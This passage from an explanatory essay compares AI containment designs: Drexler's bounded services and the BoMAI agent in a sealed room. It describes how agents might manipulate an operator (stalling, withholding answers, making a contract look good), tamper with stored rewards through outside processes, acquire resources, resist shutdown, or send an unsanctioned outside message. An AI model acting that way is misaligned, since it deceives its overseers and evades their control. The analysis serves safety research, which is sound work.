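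Daily restarts can turn short-lived agents into one long-lived agent if developers select agents by their results over many days. Developers have an obvious commercial reason to do that. The owner could stop the agents from acting as one by using a different agent every day, but would then lose the €30 a day that the preparations earn.

### Services with bounded time

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people can get most of what they want from advanced AI without building agents that pursue open-ended goals. They could instead use AI services, which typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His standard example is a translation system, whose task ends once it has translated the text it was given. The system might need superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry to translate well, but that knowledge wouldn't give it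 a reason to pursue plans in the outside world.

A service's time limit comes from its task. A translation system has nothing left to do when it reaches the end of the text, whereas a timer interrupts an agent that still has things to do. Drexler adds that when developers optimize a service for both quality and efficiency, they discourage it from using computation for anything but its task. A translation system that acquired resources or protected itself from shutdown would be worse at translating.

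His definition also limits results, which a time limit alone doesn't do. The false police tip took little time and few resources, but it resulted in a message to strangers outside the company. A service that could only suggest example tasks, not carry them out, could not have sent that message.

Bounded services can be combined to pursue an unbounded goal. Drexler expects that human organizations, or AI agents, that use such services may still compete hard for power and resources. A company could ask one service for a plan, another for a contract and a third for a review, and repeat this every week for ten years. Each service would stay within its limits while the company pursued its long-term goal. In Drexler's account, people would usually keep the strategic decisions, because strategy depends more on quality than on speed and they can examine an AI's advice before following it.

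### An episode that ends when the door opens

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a limited period with a physical barrier. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It puts text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining time step. The episode has a time limit only so that it can't go on forever.

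BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize the rewards of the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all its rewards for that episode, so a plan to gain power outside would not increase them. The one-day trading agent lacks this protection because it can affect the world while it is still receiving rewards.

BoMAI also avoids the problem with daily restarts, at least in theory. At the start of each episode, it picks the model of the world it considers most probable and plans for that episode's rewards alone. Nobody selects it for its average reward over many episodes, so it has no reason to prepare anything for the next episode.

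The agent may still have a reason to influence the operator. If an episode has 100 steps and the operator leaves after 60, the agent loses up to 40 points. It could try to keep the operator in the room by being interesting, or by holding back an answer until near the end. The time limit bounds this incentive.

Cohen and colleagues worry more that the agent might suspect its real reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the one the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change the stored number. Rewards from a finished episode could still change, so the agent would have a reason to affect the outside world.

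Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to make BoMAI favor models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that includes only the room needs less memory than one that also tracks how the agent's actions affect events outside. A model that needs ℓ memory cells has an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells reduce this weight by a factor of 1,024. They prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1.

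The proof about BoMAI assumes that every sufficiently accurate but harmful model needs more memory than the true one. As indirect support, the paper reports that successful game-playing programs tended to use more memory when the game's environment was larger. The result also applies only eventually, so BoMAI could be dangerous while it is still learning. Nobody could build it as described, because it would have to consider an enormous number of possible worlds.

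If BoMAI worked as a purchasing agent in such a room, it could recommend a contract but not sign it. The operator would have to carry the recommendation outside, and the contract could then bind the company for three years. What happened in those years would not affect BoMAI's reward, but it would have a reason to make the contract look good to the operator before the door opened.
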